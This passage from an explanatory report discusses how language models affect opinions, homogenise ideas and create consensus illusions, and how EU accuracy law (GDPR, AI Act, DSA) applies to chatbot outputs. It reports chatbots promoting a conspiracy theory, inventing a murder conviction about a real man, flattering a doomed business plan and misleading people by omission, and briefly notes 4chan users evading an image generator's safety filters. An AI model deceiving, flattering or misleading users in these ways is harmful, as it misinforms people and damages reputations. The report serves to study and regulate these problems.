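Most of the immediate change in opinion faded within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the conversations about donating had no detectable effect on a new decision to give.

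A 1.9-point shift from one conversation could still matter in a close vote if it affected enough people, and regular users might encounter the same slant many times. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people become used to them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only shortly after people used the writing assistant, so the shift might fade, or grow with daily use.

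Corrections can reverse the damage if they come quickly. After Costello and colleagues' chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory, participants had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims, and they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But if a chatbot had misled someone only by leaving things out, there would be no false claims to rebut, and someone would have to notice which facts were missing before a correction could supply them.

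## Do language models narrow the range of ideas, and whose ideas are lost?

Suppose ten people enter a story competition. Working alone, they come up with ten different plots, and the judges give the stories an average score of 5 out of 10. If each writer first asks a chatbot for an idea, the average might rise to 6, but six of the stories might be about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter. The writers score higher on average, but someone who reads all ten stories finds five plots instead of ten. No writer would notice, because each sees only their own story.

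Homogenisation, a narrowing of the range of ideas, can happen even when everything a language model says is true. There is good evidence that models' answers vary less than the answers of a group of people, and several experiments have found that people who use a model produce work more similar to each other's. But the measured effects on people are often small and depend on how they use the model, and nobody has shown that whole societies now have fewer ideas.

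### Measuring how alike two texts are

Researchers usually start with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They treat each list as an arrow and calculate the cosine similarity of two arrows by multiplying the matching numbers, adding up the results and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. The cosine similarity is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

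Real lists contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the first number measures how much a story is about the sea, and the second how much it is about family. One writer's story scores (3, 4) and another's scores (5, 0). Drawn as arrows from (0, 0), both scores have length 5, so the similarity is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.6. If the second writer follows a chatbot's suggestion and the story then scores (4, 3), the similarity rises to 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. The calculation doesn't measure how good the stories are, so quality and similarity can rise together.

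Another approach is to sort texts by the idea they contain and calculate an "effective number" of ideas, e^(−Σ p ln p), where p is each idea's share of the texts. Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4. If one idea makes up 85% of the texts and the other three 5% each, the effective number is about 1.8.

### Better stories that resemble each other

The first well-known result came from Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one short story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

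Access to one idea from GPT-4 raised ratings of the stories' novelty by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing. But the stories in both AI groups were more similar to their group's average story. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. Each increase is small, but equals about a tenth of the range of scores among people who wrote alone. The stories were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed close to what they were given.

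Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. A writer who stopped using the chatbot would probably write a worse story and add very little to the variety available to readers, so each writer has a reason to keep using it.

Studies of other tasks have found a similar pattern. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes a study in which people who used a language model individually had ideas as varied as other participants' ideas, but as a group their ideas were significantly less varied. Moon and colleagues compared essays by people with essays by GPT-4, and *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that each human essay added about two to eight times as much variety to the collection as each GPT-4 essay.

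Language models did not narrow ideas in every experiment. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a base model, or with a model trained on human feedback. Only the model trained on feedback made the essays significantly more alike. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of showing people ideas from earlier participants mixed with ideas from a model. A high proportion of AI ideas increased the variety of the group's ideas but did not make individual ideas more creative.

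These two experiments suggest that whether ideas narrow depends on which model people use and what else they see. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by instructing the model to play ten different characters, who produced a total of 300 varied plots for writers to draw on. It attributes the loss of variety to giving everyone the same assistant, not to a limit of the technology. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier research for covering only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, so a single figure for the loss of variety is unlikely to apply everywhere.

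### Do all models give the same answer?

Using chatbots from different companies may restore little variety, because their models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 real requests that had no single right answer, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching".

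Jiang and colleagues do not know why the models are so similar, but their other results suggest that preference training contributes. They collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. The scores matched the human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a small, arbitrary preference in a reward model can remove most of the variety in a model's answers. Suppose a model uses each of two equally good metaphors half the time, but the reward model scores one of them a point higher. Training raises that metaphor's share to 73% when β is 1 and to more than 99% when β is 5.

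However, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the baseline for these similarity scores was too low. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score much higher even if they contain different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that contained different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72.

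Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in the original study, even with a setting intended to increase variety. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question in the same sort of prose, but some remains after a fairer comparison.

In the study's most famous example, a plot of 1,250 metaphors for time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models, which relied heavily on the river but also used many other metaphors. Some models offered several metaphors in one answer. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside rarer images such as a glacier. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 11 other topics, most of which produced more varied answers than time did.

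People might do the same, because writers have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study had a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

### The variety of facts

Homogenisation also matters when people use chatbots to learn about the world. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of factual claims rather than the similarity of whole texts. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then calculated the effective number of claims for each topic.

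In three of the four model families tested, newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones. GPT-5, whose claims were the most varied, averaged an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic. The first 40 pages of Google search results gave 3,110, about 19% more, and the researchers consider that an underestimate of what a search offers. Models produced more varied claims when they could draw on search results. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

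The comparison describes what a whole population might encounter, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot about one topic 200 times or reads 40 web pages. A model that invented a new falsehood in every answer would score well on variety, so Wright and colleagues recommend considering variety alongside accuracy. Even so, their results count against the claim that models are steadily becoming more uniform.

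### Asking for something unusual

Users can get more varied answers by changing how they ask. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most models would write and do something else. The answers became less similar, and among those the researchers could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance. Much of the added variety may therefore have been in wording.

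*IDEAFix* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about product ideas and other solutions. Instructions could make individual ideas more unusual, but different models' ideas still overlapped heavily. If many people use the same prompt, they may converge on a less obvious answer.

Asking a model to imitate many different people doesn't fully replace asking a real group. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), every group of human participants produced more varied metaphors than the models' simulated people. Settings that increased the models' variety also made their text less coherent. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that separate sessions with a model also tend to yield less varied ideas for new products than separate people do.

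### Has AI narrowed science?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, using a language model to identify about 311,000 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But when the researchers mapped the papers by subject in a 768-dimensional space, batches of AI papers covered a range 4.63% narrower than batches of other papers. The narrowing appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields.

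The study by Hao and colleagues is weak evidence about language models. The papers it covers date from 1980 to 2025, and their most common AI methods were older statistical techniques and neural networks for tasks such as image recognition. The researchers describe their results for the most recent period as preliminary. They also identified AI papers from titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a biologist who used a chatbot to choose a topic but did not mention it there. They think much of the concentration arises because AI methods are most useful where data are plentiful. The study compared papers that use AI with papers that do not, so it does not show that the same scientists would have explored more widely without AI.

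AI can also draw researchers towards neglected subjects. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, including many whose structure nobody had worked out. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on those proteins grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. It found no such shift in early drug development.

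Convergence can be a sign of learning. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. They played better, but their opening moves became more alike. Some of the moves they abandoned were probably bad. Losing variety does more harm when nobody knows the best answer yet, because a neglected idea may turn out to be right.

### When agreement looks like evidence

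Homogenisation can also mislead people about how much agreement there is. A user who asks "What causes inflation?" may get the answer "monetary policy". The Decoder reports that the economist Andrew Peterson argues the problem with such an answer is the omission of other schools of thought, not hallucination. Li and colleagues call the resulting impression of agreement a "consensus illusion".

Someone who suspects this may ask several chatbots. If five advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, a unanimous answer is right about 99.9% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they are always unanimous but right only 80% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that the user sees five matching answers either way.

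Real models fall between these extremes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Two models choosing at random from three wrong options would match a third of the time. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so shared training may not explain all of the difference.

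People also seem to give agreement too much weight. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants received advice from an AI system and saw whether the different kinds of data it used pointed to the same conclusion. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the data agreed, but participants followed it more often when the data agreed. The experiment involved only one system, so it does not show how people react when several chatbots agree, but they seem likely to make the same mistake.

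Sasahara and colleagues show that some disagreement among advisers is healthy. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but there is a 61% chance that at least two advisers disagree with the rest. If a panel of chatbots disagrees much less than this on hard questions, its members may be making the same mistakes.

### Could cheap answers crowd out rare knowledge?

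*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates what might happen if people relied on widely held ideas for many years. The simulated people can learn from the full range of knowledge or from a cheaper AI source that leaves out rare ideas. Public beliefs converge on the truth when the AI source has no discount, but with a 20% discount they end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as they do without one.

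Suppose a thorough search takes ten hours and an AI-assisted one takes eight. People who think rare ideas aren't worth two extra hours will choose the AI. Fewer people then come across a rare idea that proves useful, so others see less reason to look for one, and even more people choose the AI. But a collapse could stop because rare ideas can become more valuable as they become more neglected, which gives people who notice this a reason to go back to the thorough search.

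Peterson's result depends on the AI source being narrow as well as easy to access. A chatbot that translated an obscure book or found a forgotten paper would make rare knowledge easier to access, which could have the opposite effect. Wright and colleagues' finding that web searches broaden models' answers supports this possibility. But the benefit could disappear if the web fills up with models' own answers. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that models' responses narrow when they retrieve documents they wrote themselves. It suggests that people could cause a similar narrowing, for instance if a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and writes an article based on the list. Software that detects AI-written text would not catch such an article, because a person wrote it.

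Knowledge collapse affects people and is distinct from "model collapse", a decline in AI systems trained on text from earlier systems. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in the research and concluded that several of the best-known scenarios are easy to avoid. Preventing model collapse would not stop people from relying on a narrow set of answers.

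*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how shared knowledge could collapse even if the AI's advice were excellent. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from government bonds, and personal knowledge, such as how much risk they can bear. The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that people usually learn both at once and so add to the shared stock of general knowledge. If an AI tells each investor what to buy, investors have less reason to learn, and the shared stock shrinks. In the mathematical model, general knowledge can eventually vanish if the AI is accurate enough and people respond by putting much less effort into learning.

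Whether this will happen depends on how much effort people would give up, which the model does not measure. In the fraction experiments, many people stopped working as soon as they had an assistant, but that shows little about what professionals do over a career. A critique, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), objects to the model's increasingly hard-to-defend assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations consist of identical people and never overlap, so older people cannot pass on what they know.

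The model implies some drastic remedies. MIT Stone Center describes a temporary ban on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. According to the critique, politics and competition make deliberately imprecise AI infeasible in most cases. A less contentious conclusion is that, in the model, better ways of sharing what people learn always help and make a collapse less likely. Encyclopedias, scientific journals and public archives already help people share what they learn.

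Using several specialised systems may also help. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare AI systems that combine people's beliefs and feed the results back to them. In the model, replacing specialised local systems with a single global one always left people worse informed about at least one topic.

### Whose knowledge disappears?

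If a model favours what is common in its training data, it is most likely to lose the ideas of people who have written little online or whose languages the data barely cover. Some philosophers regard this as an injustice as well as a loss of information.

Miranda Fricker distinguished two forms of epistemic injustice. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads people to give someone's word too little weight. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts a group needs to understand or explain its experience. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates testimonial injustice with residents of Flint, Michigan, who complained of foul-smelling tap water. Officials dismissed them until researchers found high levels of lead. The paper's example of hermeneutical injustice is transgender people in societies with little understanding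 of gender variance. Others may misinterpret what they say about themselves, which can make it harder for them to get healthcare or a job.

Kay and colleagues describe four forms that involve generative AI:

- Amplified testimonial injustice, when a model repeats prejudiced or discrediting claims from its training data. In a 2023 test that asked for false stories, ChatGPT wrote that grieving families from the Parkland school shooting were paid actors.
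- Manipulative testimonial injustice, when people deliberately use AI to discredit a group. Users of the forum 4chan shared instructions for getting around the safety filters of Microsoft's image generator to make racist and antisemitic pictures.
- Hermeneutical ignorance, when a model misrepresents experiences it has no adequate way to interpret. The image generator Midjourney produced historical "selfies" in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors all had broad American smiles.
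- Hermeneutical access injustice, when a model gives some groups worse access to knowledge. Asked about airstrikes on Kurdish targets, GPT-3.5 gave lower average death tolls in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language.

Better accuracy would fix some of the problems on this list, such as the false Parkland story and the conflicting death tolls for the same airstrike. It would do less about the pictures of smiling people. Each picture shows something people can do, but together they suggest that everyone expresses friendship as modern Americans do.

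There is experimental evidence that language models can reduce cultural differences in people's own writing. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about cultural topics, with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions moved Indian participants towards Western styles and also changed what they wrote about. They improved the Americans' efficiency more than the Indians'. The experiment measured only the texts, so it does not show whether participants came to think differently about their own culture.

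Wright and colleagues found a related imbalance in the facts models provide. They compared models' claims about topics from eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries, and did not reflect the local-language articles more for any country. All the questions were in English, so the result may not hold for questions in other languages.

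Measurements in these studies provide some support for hermeneutical ignorance. Evidence for access injustice comes from the comparison of death tolls across languages and from Poole-Dayan and colleagues' tests with non-native speakers of English, although later studies mostly found smaller differences between users. The evidence for the two testimonial forms still consists mostly of examples. Tests of dialect prejudice show that models judge some speakers unfairly, but researchers have not shown that people then believe those speakers less. People have used AI to make hateful images, but it is unclear how much these images damage the credibility of the people targeted.

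AI can also help people whom others might ignore. If an editor tends to reject work in imperfect English, a model that corrects the grammar may get a writer's ideas a fairer hearing. The 2026 experiment with metaphors suggests that this need not reduce variety much. AI polishing made people's wording more alike, but their ideas remained more varied when they worked in their native language. The study recommends that people develop ideas in their native language and use AI to refine the expression, but acknowledges that writers may not choose to work this way, because what is best for the group's variety may not be best for them.

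## What do European accuracy duties require, and which harms do they leave out?

Two main accuracy duties in European Union law affect language models, and neither requires a chatbot's answers to be true in general. The duty in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. The AI Act requires accuracy only in uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Flattery, stereotypes and misleading selection of facts mostly fall outside both laws. Other European rules can cover some of these harms, but usually only if the harm is severe or the service is very large.

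### Accuracy as a right of the person described

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires an organisation that processes personal data to keep them accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account its purpose in processing them. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected and incomplete data completed.

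Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable living person. A chatbot may therefore breach the GDPR's accuracy principle by giving the wrong birth date for a living politician, but not by giving the wrong dose for a drug or by misdescribing John Stuart Mill, who is dead and so not protected by the GDPR. Li and colleagues report that data protection authorities have nonetheless treated the principle as a tool against hallucination. Sweden's authority links it to measures such as connecting models to reliable documents, setting confidence thresholds and having people review answers.

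The accuracy principle in European data protection law protects the person the data describe, not the reader. A false statement about someone can breach it even if nobody believes the statement. A misled reader has no claim under it unless the data are about them.

### A birth date and a murder story

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The complainant also could not find out what data the company held about them. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025. It was still pending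 late that year.

The following March, noyb (2025) filed a second complaint, in Norway, about a much more damaging falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and the age gap between the two sons it described as murdered was close to the real one. Those details could have made it more convincing to a neighbour. Holmen knew at once that it was false, but he feared what would happen if it spread.

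In its complaint, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and retrain the model to give accurate results about Holmen, and suggested a fine. It argued that the authority could act because OpenAI's US company, rather than its small Irish office, controlled the model. But the case moved to Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by June 2025. About 20 months after filing the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending.

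### Correcting a model that stores no records

A hospital can correct a birth date by changing an entry in its records. OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority that its model has no such database, only numbers and code for predicting likely next words. According to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), OpenAI gives the model further training aimed at the mistake where possible. If that fails, it filters the person's information out of the model's answers.

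Further training may make the false answer rarer without eliminating it. Suppose people ask a model for someone's birth date 10,000 times a year, and retraining cuts its error rate from 30% to 1%. The model would still give a false date about 100 times a year. OpenAI could argue that it has taken every reasonable step, as Article 5 requires. But the right to correction in Article 16 contains no such qualification, so the person whose birth date is misstated could reply that the data are still wrong.

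A filter can stop the false answer more reliably, but it also removes true information. This might be acceptable for Holmen, since there is little reason for a chatbot to tell strangers about a private person. A filter is a poor remedy for a politician who wants voters to see the correct facts. The Italian authority accepted a similar compromise in April 2023, when it told OpenAI to let people correct their data or, if that was technically impossible, have the data erased.

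A third approach is to have the chatbot look facts up on the web. The Norwegian complaint acknowledges that a newer version of ChatGPT, which can search the web, might be less likely to repeat the murder story. But a search helps only if it finds a reliable page about the right person. For someone who has never been in the news, the chatbot's accurate answer may be that it does not know.

A task force of European data protection authorities concluded that OpenAI should explain how unreliable its model's answers can be, including that they may be biased, but that this explanation does not release it from the GDPR's accuracy principle. The task force noted that the purpose of OpenAI's data processing is to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate information. This could matter because the GDPR judges accuracy in light of the purpose. However, the task force also expected that users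 would take the answers as accurate.

### The Italian fine and its annulment

Italy came closest to deciding whether ChatGPT's false statements breach the GDPR. Its data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, partly because of inaccurate answers. In January 2024 it formally accused OpenAI of several breaches, including a breach of the accuracy principle. OpenAI replied that it warned users about errors, and cited a study in which its models hallucinated less than those of its main competitors.

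In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, none of it for inaccuracy. The fine comprised €9 million for failures over transparency, age checks and the legal basis for training, €5.68 million for an inadequate public information campaign and €320,000 for an unreported data breach. The Garante considered the legal question about accuracy far from resolved. It also classed the alleged inaccuracy as a breach that was still going on when OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its European base in February 2024, so it sent that part of the case to Ireland.

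The Rome court annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before OpenAI set up its Irish base. Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this argument, relying on a European opinion that an unfinished case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up its base before the final decision. The court did not examine OpenAI's other objections, and none of the breaches before it concerned accuracy.

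*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, describes the result as a procedural defeat with the practical consequences of a defeat on the merits. That may be true of the breaches behind the fine, but the annulment changed little on accuracy because the Garante had already referred that question to Ireland. Neither the fine nor its annulment shows whether a chatbot's invented story about a person is unlawful, or what a developer must do to correct it.

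### The AI Act measures a system's performance

Under the GDPR, accuracy means that a particular fact about a person is correct. Article 15 of the AI Act uses the term for how well a system performs its task across many cases. A system that is right 99% of the time might satisfy Article 15, but one of its mistakes could be a false criminal record that breaches the GDPR.

The requirement applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and some police work, as well as safety components in products such as machinery and medical devices. Wide use alone does not make an ordinary chatbot high-risk.

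The AI Act's official text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life but sets no percentage. It instead tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, which reproduces the Act's explanatory text, says the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on what the technology can generally achieve. Developers should state the expected performance in the instructions for use. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy.

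The choice of accuracy measure can therefore hide or reveal a harm. Suppose a system screens 1,000 job applicants and judges 95% of the 800 younger ones correctly, but only 75% of the 200 older ones. Its overall accuracy is 91%, which might look appropriate to an employer who doesn't see separate figures for each group. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems also go beyond accuracy. Its data rules require developers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and its human oversight rules address people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

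These duties do not yet apply. In July 2026 the Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Developers need such data to calculate separate error rates for different groups of applicants.

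### Rules that do not depend on falsehood

Several other European rules could apply to a true but misleading answer. Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone into a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

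The ban can apply even when every statement is true, so it could in principle cover a chatbot that deceives people by selecting facts. It also covers systems that distort behaviour without being designed to. But a regulator would have to show what the person would otherwise have decided and that the harm was significant. The 2026 amendments did not make this easier. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes two new bans, one on systems that generate intimate images without consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

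The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats manipulation as a risk of powerful models. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks that could spread widely through society, commit to assess and reduce harmful manipulation. This means the strategic use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The experiments on political persuasion measure something close to this. It is much less clear that the code covers a chatbot that tells one user that a poor business plan is brilliant.

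The GDPR also requires organisations to process personal data fairly. In guidance on data protection by design, European authorities interpret this as ruling out processing that is unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the person concerned. Fairness is broader than accuracy and could cover a damaging use of correct facts. But it applies only to personal data, and because the standard is vague, it gives developers less guidance than a duty to correct specific errors, such as a wrong birth date.

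The Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, covers a still wider range of harms, but only the largest online platforms and search engines must assess and reduce the systemic risks it describes. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union that the Commission has designated. The risks include those to public debate, elections, fundamental rights and people's mental well-being, whether or not any content is false. Google's search engine is designated, so AI summaries built into it are part of a regulated service.

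A standalone chatbot is harder to classify because the Act's hosting rules concern information that users supply, and a chatbot writes its own answers. A chatbot that searches the web looks more like a search engine. Even where the Act applies, it requires the company to manage risks across its service but does not give users a right to a balanced answer.

### Three outputs under the rules

Suppose a chatbot falsely claims that Anna Berg, a real person, was convicted of fraud. In a second case, a recruiter asks it about a 62-year-old applicant. It correctly states the applicant's age, mentions that their last software course was ten years ago, and adds that older workers on average report more difficulty with new software. In a third case, a user plans to put all their savings into a café on a street where three others have closed, and the chatbot replies, "Your passion will set you apart."

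| Rule | False fraud claim | Stereotyped profile | Praise for the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR accuracy | Covered | Facts are correct, but may be incomplete | Probably not covered |
| GDPR fairness | Possibly covered | Covered if the processing is unlawfully discriminatory | Uncertain |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk uses only | Applies to hiring systems from December 2027 | Not covered |
| AI Act, manipulation ban | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply | Applies only if all its conditions are met |
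| Code of practice | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply | Relevant only as part of a larger risk |
| Digital Services Act | Designated services only | Designated services only | Designated services only |

Berg has the clearest case, although Holmen's experience suggests she might wait a long time for a decision. The applicant could ask the developer to complete the profile, for instance by adding that they have used the new software for years, but they would first have to know the profile existed. The general sentence about older workers is not data about the applicant, unless a regulator accepts that using it to describe them makes it so.

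A company that sells a model for screening applicants will have to meet the high-risk requirements. If the recruiter instead pastes the application into an ordinary chatbot, it is less clear who has those duties, because the developer did not offer it for screening. An employer who rejects the applicant because of their age may break employment law in either case, but that law covers the decision, not the quality of the profile.

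The café owner has the weakest protection. The reply is a prediction, so it contains no false fact to correct. Losing all one's savings could count as significant harm, but ordinary encouragement is probably not a manipulative technique, and the owner had already made the plan. A long series of messages designed to keep a lonely user paying for a service would be a stronger case.

None of these rules clearly covers the gradual loss of a skill. They are also hard to apply to homogenisation, because each answer may be accurate, fair and harmless to the person who receives it. Homogenisation might still count as a risk to public debate on a designated service.

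### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that a new duty should fill part of this gap. They introduce the term "careless speech" for subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers that a model presents confidently as truth. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of "bullshit", speech meant to have an effect regardless of whether it is true. Unlike defamation, careless speech need not injure an identifiable person. Its harm builds gradually in science, education and public debate.

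Wachter and colleagues found that European law contained few explicit duties to tell the truth, and that most of them applied to particular sectors, professions or public institutions. They propose such a duty for language model providers, drawing on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries. Providers would have to minimise careless speech, align their models with the truth through open and democratic processes, and make their sources more varied and representative.

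The duty would therefore cover some true statements. A chatbot that reported only the studies in which rent caps helped tenants would fall short, because it oversimplified the evidence and left out other findings. A chatbot might also fall short if it presented the standard reading of Mill as settled, or used an accurate average to give a biased picture of an older worker. The requirement for varied sources could also slow homogenisation. Wachter and colleagues mention sycophancy as a bias that human raters introduce, but the duty fits flattery less well because there is often no body of evidence to check praise for a user's plan against.

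One proposed legal model is a German case in which Google was liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a businessman whose name prompted the words "Scientology" and "fraud". The case shows that a company can be responsible for words its software puts together from other people's text. But the court required Google to act only once it knew of a violation, not to check suggestions in advance. That works when someone recognises a false claim about themselves and complains, but no one is similarly placed to complain when a thousand answers about economics all omit the same school of thought.

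The proposal's hardest problem is deciding what counts as true. Wachter and colleagues concede that removing every falsehood and half-truth before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge, which they doubt anyone could create. A regulator could instead require good methods, such as using reliable sources and stating uncertainty. Democratic processes might make the choice of sources more legitimate, but a majority can be wrong, and a government could use a truth duty to favour its own account of a disputed event. European human rights law protects freedom of expression, including the right to receive information, and does not limit that protection to true statements.

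A duty that covers omission would also be hard to enforce. Every short answer leaves something out, so a regulator would have to decide which omissions matter, and people often disagree about that. When participants in the study of the simulated shop labelled misleading or empty language, their agreement was close to chance. A cautious developer might respond with longer, more hedged answers, or refuse to discuss contested subjects. A requirement to include varied viewpoints could give weak claims about vaccines more space than the evidence justifies.

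Li and colleagues share much of Wachter and colleagues' diagnosis but put less faith in a standard of truth. They accept efforts to make models more accurate, but also want other safeguards, such as clearer expressions of uncertainty, more control for users and oversight by several institutions. These safeguards would be easier to check than the truth of a model's answers. For example, a regulator does not need to decide which studies of rent caps are right to test whether a chatbot says their findings conflict.

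## Can a duty of accuracy discourage work against bias in the United States?

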